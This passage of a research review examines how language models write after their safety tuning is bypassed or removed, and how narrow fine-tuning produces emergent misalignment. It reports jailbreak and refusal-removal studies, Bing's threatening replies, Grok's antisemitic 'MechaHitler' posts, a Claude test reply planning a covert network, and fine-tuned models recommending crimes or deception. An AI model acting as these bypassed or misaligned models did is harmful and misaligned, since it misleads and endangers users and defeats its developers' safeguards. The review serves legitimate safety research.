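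Differences in method may explain part of the disagreement. Pucci and colleagues' program searched for set phrases, so it could miss a caution that was worded unusually, whereas *MedPRESS* used a judge that assessed the whole answer. The studies also tested different models and applied different kinds of pressure.

Researchers disagree on how to classify a harmful answer with a warning. *Do-Not-Answer* (2023) counts general advice with suitable disclaimers as safe. *Code Red!* (2025), which covers programming requests, counts a harmful answer as harmful even with a warning, because users may ignore the warning or treat it as a formality. This choice affects measurements of style, because if a researcher classes cautious answers as safe and then studies only the unsafe ones, bypassed text will look blunter than it is.

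### How good the answers are

Early studies found that replies were often poor when a prompt got past safety tuning. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, had five people rate 1,361 replies to forbidden requests on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (full harmful compliance). A program that counted every reply without a refusal phrase as a success overestimated these ratings by an average of 0.48. Many of the replies it counted as successes were vacuous or incoherent.

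Souly and colleagues proposed a grader that also considers the quality of the answer:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 1 for an explicit refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A reply that complies and rates 0.75 for specificity and 0.25 for convincingness scores 0.5. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) still uses the same three questions. None of them covers style, so a bulleted list and a sea shanty with the same information could score the same. But a grader may find the list more convincing, since Bharadwaj and colleagues found that people and reward models favour lists.

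A low score could mean that the model was partly unwilling to answer or that the unusual input confused it. To separate these explanations, Souly and colleagues gave GPT-4o ordinary exam questions, which it has no reason to refuse, with the same alterations. They also gave the altered harmful requests to Dolphin, a model trained to drop its safety tuning. In both tests, the alterations that made ordinary models comply most tended to make the answers worse. The researchers concluded that bypassing safety tuning generally makes replies less coherent, factual, detailed and relevant. But the exam measured only accuracy, so the evidence for the other faults is less direct.

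Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided the problem of grading harmful answers. They made models refuse harmless mathematics and biology questions, got past those refusals, and checked the answers against the known solutions. Their measure is the share of normal accuracy that the model loses:

loss = (normal accuracy − accuracy after the bypass) / normal accuracy

Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems. In the worst condition it lost 91 per cent of that accuracy and solved only about 8 per cent of the problems. In other conditions it lost almost no accuracy.

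A wrong answer could still read like a good tutor's. In one example, the model compared the earnings of two workers who were paid in goods. It explained its calculation in detail but misapplied some pay rises in an intermediate step, so it arrived at a difference of 7 kilograms instead of 20. A reader who judged the reply by its orderly working would probably have trusted it.

The study can't show how often a reply keeps this form, because Nikolić and colleagues counted a bypass as successful only if the answer came in a required format. A reply that dropped the format for a character's voice would not have been included in the average.

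Newer models lose less accuracy when their safety tuning is bypassed. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude models on five sets of multiple-choice science questions. The small Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1 per cent of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort lost 7.7 per cent. Across the models, the loss was 21.8 per cent on the test that needed the most reasoning and 12.0 per cent on the one that needed the least. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers asked each question in ten ways and reported the best result for each kind of bypass. Nikolić and colleagues had found no such benefit from size among three Llama models, so the improvement may depend on more than the number of parameters.

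Multiple-choice scores don't measure prose directly, but they suggest that confused or empty answers, which were common in 2024, are no longer a reliable sign that someone has bypassed a strong model's safety tuning.

A friendly answer without useful detail may come from safety tuning that worked. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) treats "partial compliance", in which a model appears cooperative but is deliberately vague or incomplete, as one of several ways to refuse. OpenAI trains GPT-5 to do something similar with borderline requests.

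### Replies in the voice of a role

Souly and colleagues give an example of a reply in character, with a completely different voice but no harmful help. It begins "Mwahahahaha, what a fun and unusual request for me!" and promises to comply, but the rest is only the user's question broken into a list. Two earlier automatic graders counted it as a complete success, while the new one gave it zero.

The best-known cases of a changed voice come from deployed products. Microsoft launched a chatbot for its Bing search engine in February 2023 and later confirmed that it ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, among other technologies (Microsoft, 2023). According to Silicon Republic, the chatbot told a New York Times reporter that it wanted to be free and made personal remarks about his marriage. Other testers posted replies that TechFinitive's *Microsoft responds to Bing AI chat search engine 'confusion'* describes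 as strange and sometimes threatening.

Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a company post from that month, gives two reasons for the odd replies. In sessions of 15 or more questions, the model could lose track of which question it was answering. It also sometimes reflected the tone of the user's messages, which could produce "a style we didn't intend". Microsoft said this took a lot of prompting and that most users wouldn't encounter it, but gave no rate. It soon limited conversations to five turns. The explanation fits later work on persona drift, though Microsoft published no experiment to support it. It's also unclear whether every odd reply broke a safety rule, since declaring a wish to be free is out of character for a search assistant but doesn't help anyone do harm.

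In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic comments on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI first responded by promising to remove the posts and block hate speech (Bloomberg Government, *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts*, 2025). It later blamed a faulty system prompt rather than the language model (The Decoder, *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*). The faulty update had been live for 16 hours (Engadget, *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*).

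Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, reproduces xAI's explanation. The company tested parts of Grok's prompt separately and concluded that three instructions had together led Grok to set aside its core values to engage the user and to reinforce any hate speech already in the thread. One instruction was to be blunt and not to fear giving offence. Another was "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response." The third was to reply like a human and be engaging.

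Grok normally sounds much more like other assistants. In *@GrokSet* (2026), a collection of its public conversations, one user complained about censorship. Grok began with "I get your frustration" and then gave a balanced account of X's moderation.

xAI's explanation is plausible because Grok usually has other people's writing to imitate. *Asking Grok* (2026) examined 169,137 requests to the chatbot and found that 79.8 per cent were replies within an existing thread. A model with an instruction to match the tone of a hateful thread has a strong cue to write hatefully, and pretraining has taught it how.

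But the case doesn't show that matching tone was enough. The instruction about giving offence encouraged certain opinions as well as a manner, and the published explanation has no separate figures for each instruction. xAI also had a commercial reason to blame a few lines that it could delete. If the company's account is right, the case shows that a change of instructions can alter both voice and safety within a day.

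### Replies that stop reading like an assistant's

There is little evidence for the third outcome. Researchers reported in 2023 that a deployed chatbot could stop conversing and start reproducing passages of its training data. A commenter in the forum discussion recalls that GPT-4 once behaved more like a base model and continued text that it would otherwise have declined to write. The commenter gives no transcript, and no one appears to have published how often this happens in current models.

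Researchers would also need to distinguish a return to base-model writing from incoherence. Souly and colleagues describe some incoherent replies, but a base model can write coherent prose in whatever register it is continuing. The detector Pangram could help, since it flagged tuned models' text far more often than base models'. A low score alone wouldn't prove such a return, because a tuned model might also escape detection by writing convincingly in a character's voice.

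### A change of register without a safety failure

A model can stop writing like an assistant even when nobody has bypassed its safety tuning. In an experiment described in Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude 4, a report on the models' safety and behaviour, researchers had two copies of Claude Opus 4 talk to each other with minimal instructions, such as "You have complete freedom". The copies began with polite greetings and questions about being an AI. They went on to discuss consciousness, then thanked each other lavishly, and by 30 turns most conversations had reached spiritual themes. Some ended in emojis, Sanskrit or messages that described silence.

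Anthropic counted words in 200 of these conversations, each 30 turns long. "Consciousness" appeared in all of them, on average 95.7 times. "Dance" averaged 60.0 uses per conversation, "eternal" 53.8 and "love" 52.8. "Dance" and "eternal" were widespread, each appearing in at least 99 per cent of conversations. The spiral emoji averaged 15.0 uses, but one conversation contained 2,725 of them, about nine tenths of the total, so that average is a poor guide to a typical conversation.

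These counts have no baseline for how often Claude would use "eternal" in a long conversation with a person, and nobody counted "crucial" or closing offers in the same text. Still, these conversations are much less like an assistant's ordinary writing than the numbered list in *Know Thy Judge* is, and their content is harmless. When the copies could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, with plenty of gratitude but usually no spirals. The strangest text seems to appear only in long exchanges where each copy builds on the other's last message.

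The same shift occurred within 50 turns in about 13 per cent of Anthropic's automated safety tests, some of which gave Claude harmful tasks. In one example, a simulated user tried to draw out dangerous behaviour. Claude's early reply was both the most worrying text in the example and the most like an assistant's, with a plan for a covert network set out in a bulleted list under a "Phase 1" heading. Later Claude wrote about "profound beauty", and it finished with short mystical verses.

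### The missing comparison

A few searches found no study that counts style markers in matched replies from ordinary use and from bypassed safety tuning. Choosing the right replies to compare is the harder part of such a study, since the markers are easy to measure. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of French chatbot replies, counts headers, lists, bold text, code blocks and emojis with simple search patterns. *Who's Your Judge?* (2025) adds hedges, contractions, passives and connectives such as "moreover".

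An altered input can change the prose by itself, even when the request is harmless. In *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026), an instruction to hedge made answers from a Llama and a Qwen model about 26 per cent less comprehensive, and an instruction to avoid jargon cut Qwen's answers from 436 to 145 words.

A researcher should therefore put a harmless request into the same altered input as the harmful one. The table gives invented counts of list items per 1,000 words.

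| Request | Plain input | Altered input |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 30 | 12 |
| Harmful | Refusal | 11 |

The count falls by 19, from 30 in an ordinary answer to 11 in the bypassed reply. The altered input lowers the count by 18 even for a harmless request, so getting past safety tuning could account for only the remaining 1.

The two requests should also share a topic. For example, both could concern the same medicine, with one asking how to store it and the other how to misuse it. Both should ask the model to take the same role and write a reply of similar length. Rates per 1,000 words don't fully correct for length, because a closing offer usually appears once however long the reply is. The researcher could compare equal-length passages for most markers and count openings and endings once per reply. *What Wins a Vote?* analyses length separately from formatting because a longer answer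 may be more complete.

Whoever decides which replies complied must also ignore apologies and disclaimers, since these are among the markers.

With Nikolić and colleagues' method, researchers could do much of this without producing harmful text. They could make a model refuse harmless cooking questions, get past the refusals, and compare the answers with those the model gave before. Cooking would suit this better than mathematics because the answers have more room for warnings, lists and friendly offers. An artificial refusal about recipes may not behave exactly like a real one about weapons, but a large change in style would be a good reason to look for the same effect in ordinary safety tuning.

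### Could missing markers reveal a bypass?

Suppose such a study found that the usual markers were missing from 30 per cent of bypassed replies and 10 per cent of other replies. Missing markers would still be a poor way to detect bypassed replies if only 1 reply in 1,000 were bypassed, because most replies without markers would be ordinary ones. The table works through this invented example for a million replies.

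| | Markers absent | Markers present | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassed | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Not bypassed | 99,900 | 899,100 | 999,000 |

Of the 100,200 replies without markers, 300 are bypassed, or about 0.3 per cent. An alarm triggered by missing markers would be wrong more than 99 per cent of the times it went off, and would still miss 700 of the 1,000 bypassed replies. Finding the markers would be hardly more informative, lowering the chance of a bypass only from 0.1 to about 0.08 per cent.

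Even if every bypassed reply lacked markers, only about 1 per cent of replies without markers would be bypassed ones, because the 99,900 ordinary replies without markers would still outnumber the 1,000 bypassed ones. If the original 30 per cent of bypassed replies lacked markers, the alarm would be right half the time only if about 3 in 10,000 ordinary replies lacked them too. The real figure would be far higher, because some users ask for a poem, a line of code or a one-word answer.

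## How models write after refusals or style are trained out

Changing a model's weights allows a cleaner test than changing its input, because the altered model can answer ordinary questions in the usual chat format. Researchers can then compare its prose with the original's without accounting for the effects of an unusual prompt. They can also remove either the model's refusals or its style and see whether the other changes.

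### Models with their refusals removed

*Different Paths to Harmful Compliance* (Kabir and Tiganj, 2026) found that models that complied equally with harmful requests differed greatly in how far their other behaviour had drifted, but it measured abilities and answers to personality questionnaires, not prose style. Nobody seems to have published a count of style markers in the same model's harmless answers before and after its refusals were removed.

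The nearest substitute is Farzulla (2026), *Genre Mimicry vs. Ethical Reasoning in Abliterated Language Models*, a self-published working paper that counts only disclaimers. Farzulla argues that models learn to give warnings partly from the genres they imitate. Financial writing is full of regulatory notices, and security tutorials include reminders to get permission first, but crime fiction describes violence without any warning. A model that has lost its safety tuning might therefore still include warnings when it writes for an investor, because financial writing usually has them.

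Farzulla collected 215 replies to harmful requests from nine models. Seven had their safety tuning removed, according to the people who released them, and two still had theirs. The share of replies with a disclaimer was 77.8 per cent for finance and fraud, 67.3 for chemistry, 50.8 for information security and 30.4 for violence. Across all topics, it was 49.0 per cent for the seven altered models and 70.0 per cent for the two ordinary ones. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that most of the disclaimers remained after the refusals were removed.

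The design can't support that conclusion, because none of the altered models was made from either ordinary model. The altered models' rates ranged from 15.0 to 75.0 per cent, and the highest was above both ordinary models' rates (72.5 and 65.0). Two of the nine models picked at random would average at least as high as the ordinary pair about 14 per cent of the time (5 of the 36 possible pairs). Farzulla's test of the difference gives p = 0.009, but it treats replies from the same model as independent.

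The raters also counted an explicit refusal as a disclaimer. Ordinary models presumably refuse more often, so the gap in actual warnings may be smaller than 21 points. The raters could see which model had written each reply, and the study included no harmless requests for comparison. Farzulla acknowledges these limits. The paper also describes 40 core prompts that every model received, but seven of the nine models have fewer than 40 replies.

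The study is therefore only weak evidence that cautious wording can outlast refusal. The disclaimers rarely took the place of harmful help, since Llama Guard, an automatic safety classifier, judged 98 of the 118 replies with a disclaimer to be unsafe. Pucci and colleagues, by contrast, found almost no warnings in Llama's and Qwen's advice about food, but they searched for set phrases, while Farzulla's raters also counted any suggestion to consult a professional.

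OpenAI has a better pair of models for this purpose, the normal GPT-4o and a "helpful-only" version described in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI left safety-related requests and refusals out of the helpful-only model's post-training data, then trained it to answer every request. Comparing the two models' harmless answers would come close to the missing experiment on safety data, though the models also differ in what training rewarded.

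Wang and colleagues studied the model's harmful behaviour and don't report how it writes. The model scored 7 per cent on their test for malicious or unethical answers because of a few narrow habits, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user. A model trained without refusals can therefore differ from the normal one in more than its willingness to comply, so its style might differ too.

### Reversing the assistant training

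In August 2025, Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell Tech and a researcher at Meta, tried to undo all of the post-training of gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model whose weights OpenAI had released that month, by training it further on ordinary web text. According to VentureBeat (2025), the resulting model, gpt-oss-20b-base, no longer reasoned step by step by default. It continued whatever text it received, in prose that read like a web page. It also complied with requests that the original would have refused, such as requests for instructions on building a weapon.

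The assistant's style and its refusals disappeared together, which is consistent with post-training adding them as a single change. But training on ordinary web text could also displace both if they were separate, because such text contains little of either. The case shows that one intervention can remove both behaviours, but not that it is impossible to remove one without the other.

Morris noticed that the model sometimes still behaved like a polite chatbot when a prompt labelled the speakers as a human and an assistant. With the original chat template, it could still work through reasoning problems, though less well than before. Some of OpenAI's post-training may therefore have survived, with its effects appearing only under the right prompt. Or the model may have been imitating chatbot conversations from the web, as a recent base model might.

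VentureBeat doesn't report any check of whether the refusals return along with the polite manner. If the polite version refused requests again, the two behaviours would seem to be linked, but if it still complied with every request, they would seem to be separable.

Critics on X questioned whether Morris had recovered a base model. He replied that he wasn't claiming to have found OpenAI's original weights, only to have "recovered the base model's distribution with some error". He meant that his model assigns text roughly the same probabilities as OpenAI's base model would, even if its weights differ.

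Two facts support Morris's claim. He changed only a small part of the network, so most of the information in it must come from OpenAI's training. His model also reproduced passages from three of the six books he tried, which it had probably memorised in pretraining. But the tuned model had presumably memorised the same passages, so reproducing them doesn't show that his model's probabilities match those of the original base model. Any model trained on web text will write more like the web, whatever its base version was like.

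Nobody outside OpenAI can check how closely Morris's version matches the real base model of gpt-oss-20b, because the company hasn't released it. Other developers suspected that the gpt-oss models had learned largely from synthetic text. If that was true of their pretraining, the real base model may write less like an ordinary web page than Morris's version does. The method's error could be measured on a tuned model with a public base version, using the KL divergence between the recovered and real base models. Morris told VentureBeat that he planned to try other tuned models, such as Qwen.

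The evidence about this model's writing is also thin. It consists mostly of its maker's impressions from short tests, with no refusal rate or count of markers before or after.

### Training away the assistant's style

Researchers have measured the removal of style much more carefully. In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) fine-tuned four assistants (GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini and two Llama models) to write like Twitter users, using 800 to 2,000 tweets about random subjects. They then asked the original and fine-tuned versions for casual tweets expressing the same opinions as 11,000 human tweets on subjects such as Brexit and climate change. All the human tweets predate ChatGPT. The paper calls the original assistants "base models", but they are tuned models in the sense used here.

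To compare the tweets, Dawkins and colleagues used the rank-biserial correlation. If someone picks one of the model's tweets and one human tweet at random, then for a given feature

r = P(the model's tweet has more of it) − P(the human tweet has more of it)

A value of 0 means that neither the model's tweets nor the human ones tend to have more, and a value of 1 means that every tweet by the model has more than every human one. The table gives some of the results for GPT-4o.

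| Feature | Original GPT-4o | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Emojis | 0.92 | 0.05 |
| Length | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| Contractions | 0.39 | −0.02 |
| Adverbs | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| Nominalisations | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Offensive language | −0.11 | 0.02 |
| Mentions of other users | −0.47 | 0.11 |
| Hashtags | 0.26 | −0.29 |

Across the 20 features in the paper's main comparison, the average size of the difference fell from 0.27 to 0.06. Seventeen ended below 0.1, which the researchers treat as no effect. Hashtags went from too frequent to too rare, possibly because the training tweets were about random subjects, while many of the human tweets were about causes that people organise around hashtags, such as #MeToo.

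The original GPT-4o mostly erred by overdoing the casual style. It overused emojis and contractions, but it used nominalisations, which are typical of assistants' essays, only slightly too often. An instruction had evidently moved it from its usual register to an exaggerated version of the requested one. Training on real tweets corrected the exaggeration.

The detector GPTZero distinguished the original GPT-4o's tweets from people's with 94.5 per cent accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 49.4 per cent, no better than guessing, for the version trained on the larger set of tweets. Human readers' accuracy fell from 61.2 to 53.9 per cent. But a classifier trained on the fine-tuned model's output was right 71.6 per cent of the time, down from 99.9 per cent, so the model's tweets still differed from people's in ways that neither GPTZero nor most people could recognise.

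In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for literary passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 well-known authors. Each prompt included 20 sample passages and a description of the author's style, but the AI-text detector Pangram still flagged 97 per cent of the results as AI-written. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, and Pangram flagged only 3 per cent of the passages these models wrote.

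Each fine-tuned copy wrote one passage for the study, so 3 per cent means 1 passage out of 30. The 95 per cent confidence interval reaches about 17 per cent, still far below 97 per cent. The mix of models also differs between the two groups, since all the fine-tuned passages came from GPT-4o. Even so, changing the weights removed most of what Pangram detects, which detailed instructions and samples had left in place.

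The passages also had to satisfy expert readers, who were students and graduates of leading American creative writing programmes. They compared each passage with one that another trained writer had produced for the same task, without knowing which was which. The paper reports an odds ratio, the odds of choosing the AI passage divided by the odds of choosing the human one. If readers choose the AI passage with probability p, the ratio is

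(p / (1 − p))²

For fidelity to the author's style, the ratio rose from 0.16 with prompting to 8.16 with fine-tuning, so p rose from about 29 to 74 per cent. For quality, p rose from about 27 to 58 per cent. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports the same reversal among expert readers. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) found near-maximum scores for writing style and narrative voice after fine-tuning in two languages.

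Clichés seem to be part of what changed. Cliché density accounted for 16.4 per cent of the link between a high Pangram score and the experts' dislike of a passage before fine-tuning, and 1.3 per cent afterwards, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. They conclude that fine-tuning reduces the assistant's habits rather than just hiding them from the detector.

### Whether restyled models still refuse

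Dawkins and colleagues and Chakrabarty and colleagues removed much of the assistant's style in different ways, but in their main experiments they didn't test whether the models still refused harmful requests. Anand and colleagues used a third method, removing a style direction from models' activations, and didn't test refusals either.

Fine-tuning on harmless data may weaken a model's refusals, an effect the blogger yongzx treats as well known in *"Emergent misalignment" vs "Jailbroken models"*. *When Style Breaks Safety* found that fine-tuning on harmless requests for lists or poems made Llama more willing to comply with harmful requests.

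If almost any fine-tuning weakens refusals, then a drop in refusals after training an assistant on tweets wouldn't show that style and refusal have a common source. A better test would fine-tune two copies of the assistant on the same harmless questions, one with answers in its usual style and the other with answers in the style of tweets. The results would suggest a link with style only if the second copy lost more refusals than the first.

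The original GPT-4o used less offensive language in its tweets than people did, but after fine-tuning it used about as much. This small loss of restraint in vocabulary is weak evidence of whether the model would write abuse on request.

Fine-tuning caused a larger change in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), where it made models recall copyrighted books word for word. Developers generally don't want assistants to recite these books. On one measure of recall, fine-tuned GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models scored 5.6 to 5.7 times the baseline for *Gone Girl*, and the fine-tuned GPT model scored 10.7 times the baseline for *Life of Pi*.

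Training had therefore either weakened a learned restraint or made the models better at continuing a novel. Chakrabarty and colleagues found no passages copied from the training books in their models' output, but they had asked for new scenes, which makes recitation less likely.

Training on human prose may affect a model's values as well as its style. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-4o became slightly incoherent and gave some harmful answers soon after they started training it on harmless text written by people. The effect was mild, and they don't say which features of the text caused it.

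### Narrow training that changes a model's values

Training on a narrow task can also change a model's values. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4o, after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code, sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives the original rates of misaligned answers as 20 per cent on eight selected questions and 6 per cent on 48 questions fixed in advance.

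The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course, so the code alone can't explain it. One explanation is that the training strengthens a character who would plant such code without telling the user, and who also has other bad opinions. That would fit the account of post-training as selecting a persona.

Emergent misalignment differs from a loss of refusals. yongzx points out that Betley's insecure-code models refused harmful requests more often than models trained to comply with them, yet behaved worse in other tests, such as deception tests. Wang and colleagues trained helpful-only and normal versions of GPT-4o on bad advice and found about as much misalignment in both. In a separate reinforcement learning experiment, however, the helpful-only models became substantially more misaligned than the normal ones.

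Training sometimes changed the values expressed in a model's answers without changing their form. Wang and colleagues print a reply from a GPT-4o model they had trained on wrong car maintenance advice. Asked for ten quick ways to make money, it gave a numbered list that began with robbing a bank. The layout is what one would expect from an ordinary assistant, but the request invited a list, so the example doesn't show how often the model would have used one unprompted.

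In other cases the voice also changed. Models trained on glaringly wrong advice gave satirical or absurd answers more often than models trained on subtly wrong advice. Models could also pick up the format of their training data. Those trained on insecure code tended to answer unrelated questions with code.

Published misalignment rates are a poor guide to how often a model's voice changes. Wang and colleagues used a grader that classed satirical and absurd answers as incoherent, and they replaced incoherent answers with new samples. The main scores are therefore based mostly on answers that still read like sincere replies.

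Wang and colleagues also used a sparse autoencoder to find the ten features of GPT-4o's activations that most strongly control misalignment. The strongest represents what they call a "toxic persona", and amplifying it made the model answer like a comically evil character. Most of the other nine represent a tone or genre, such as sarcastic advice, satire, scathing reviews, fan fiction, understatement and first-person narrative. Terrible advice in human writing is often a joke, so a model that becomes more likely to give it may also adopt a joking tone.

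The original o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, often referred to its role as ChatGPT in its reasoning traces. After reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers, the traces sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" or "edgy" persona instead.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar changes in Llama, Qwen and two Gemma models. Training on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice strengthened features for sarcasm, manipulation and role-play, and weakened features for refusal, empathetic language and the model's identity as an assistant. Most of the features that changed had no obvious connection to values, and many concerned the structure of conversations.

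The researchers then tried to reverse the misalignment by strengthening single features. In a Gemma 2 model trained on bad medical advice, strengthening a feature labelled "polite uncertainty markers" cut misaligned answers from 27.5 to 1.25 per cent. In Llama, strengthening a feature for claiming to be an assistant cut them from 22.9 to 1.7 per cent. This is the most direct evidence that an assistant's manner and values are linked inside a model, because a feature that seems to represent hedging also affected whether the advice was malicious.

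But the label is only an interpretation of the texts that activate the feature most strongly, and the feature may also represent real caution. Vetter and colleagues didn't count hedges in the altered answers. They tested whether randomly chosen features could cause misalignment, but describe no similar control for the attempts to reverse it.

Another experiment separated the content of the training text from its form. The researchers searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the features linked to misalignment. These documents were often about villains, domination and manipulation. The researchers then trained three models on documents like these and measured how many of the models' answers were misaligned but still coherent.

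| Training text | Highest rate of misaligned answers (per cent) | Incoherent answers in the same test (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Web documents, lightly edited | 4.6 | 32.1 |
| Questions and answers that a model wrote from the documents | 10.8 | 5.0 |

Models trained on the unedited documents often produced text that resembled a web page instead of an answer. Sinister human prose could evidently disrupt the form of the assistant's answers without making the assistant consistently malicious, while similar material written as an assistant's answers changed its values more. The content also mattered. Questions and answers based on random documents had a smaller effect (4.0 per cent in the larger Gemma model, compared with 10.4 per cent for the selected documents at the same training setting).

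The scoring exaggerates this contrast because an answer counted as misaligned only if the judge also found it coherent, and a reply that reads like a fragment of a web page will often fail that test. Vetter and colleagues also can't tell whether the question-and-answer format mattered or the phrasing of the model that wrote the pairs. Using human-written answers to the same questions would separate the two.

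Misaligned models don't seem to share one style. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) trained a Qwen model on six datasets and found qualitatively different personas. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that after harmful training, models gave more extreme ratings and answered less consistently when asked repeatedly in the same role. Some of what looks like a new character may therefore be the model losing its ability to keep any character consistent.

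The original assistant is also easy to bring back. When Wang and colleagues trained their misaligned GPT-4o on 120 examples of secure code, its misalignment score fell to 0.1 per cent. They didn't check whether its tone recovered at the same rate.

### What each intervention changed

The table lists the results by intervention. Researchers have usually measured either refusals or style after changing a model, and the only case where both were reported has no figures for either.

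| Intervention | Refusals | Style | Not measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals removed (Farzulla) | Removed, according to the models' makers | Disclaimers in 49 per cent of replies, against 70 per cent in two unrelated models | Other markers, and the same models before the change |
| Safety data left out of GPT-4o's post-training (Wang and colleagues) | Trained to answer every request | No results | Any marker |
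| Assistant training reversed in gpt-oss-20b (VentureBeat) | Complied with requests that the original refused | Ordinary web prose, with the assistant sometimes returning in chat-like prompts | Rates of refusal and of any marker |
| Fine-tuning on tweets (Dawkins and colleagues) | No results | Most differences from human tweets nearly gone | Refusals |
| Fine-tuning on one author's books (Chakrabarty and colleagues) | No results | Share flagged by Pangram down from 97 to 3 per cent | Refusals |
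| Style direction removed (Anand and colleagues) | No results | Plainer prose, and far fewer texts flagged in most models | Refusals |
| Narrow training on insecure code (yongzx, Wang and colleagues) | More frequent than in models trained to comply | Some answers in the form of code | Lists, hedges and stock words |
| Narrow training on bad advice (Wang and colleagues, Vetter and colleagues) | Weaker refusal features in four open models | Sometimes a tidy list, sometimes satire | Lists, hedges and stock words |
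| Fine-tuning on sinister web documents (Vetter and colleagues) | No results | Often like a web page | Refusals |
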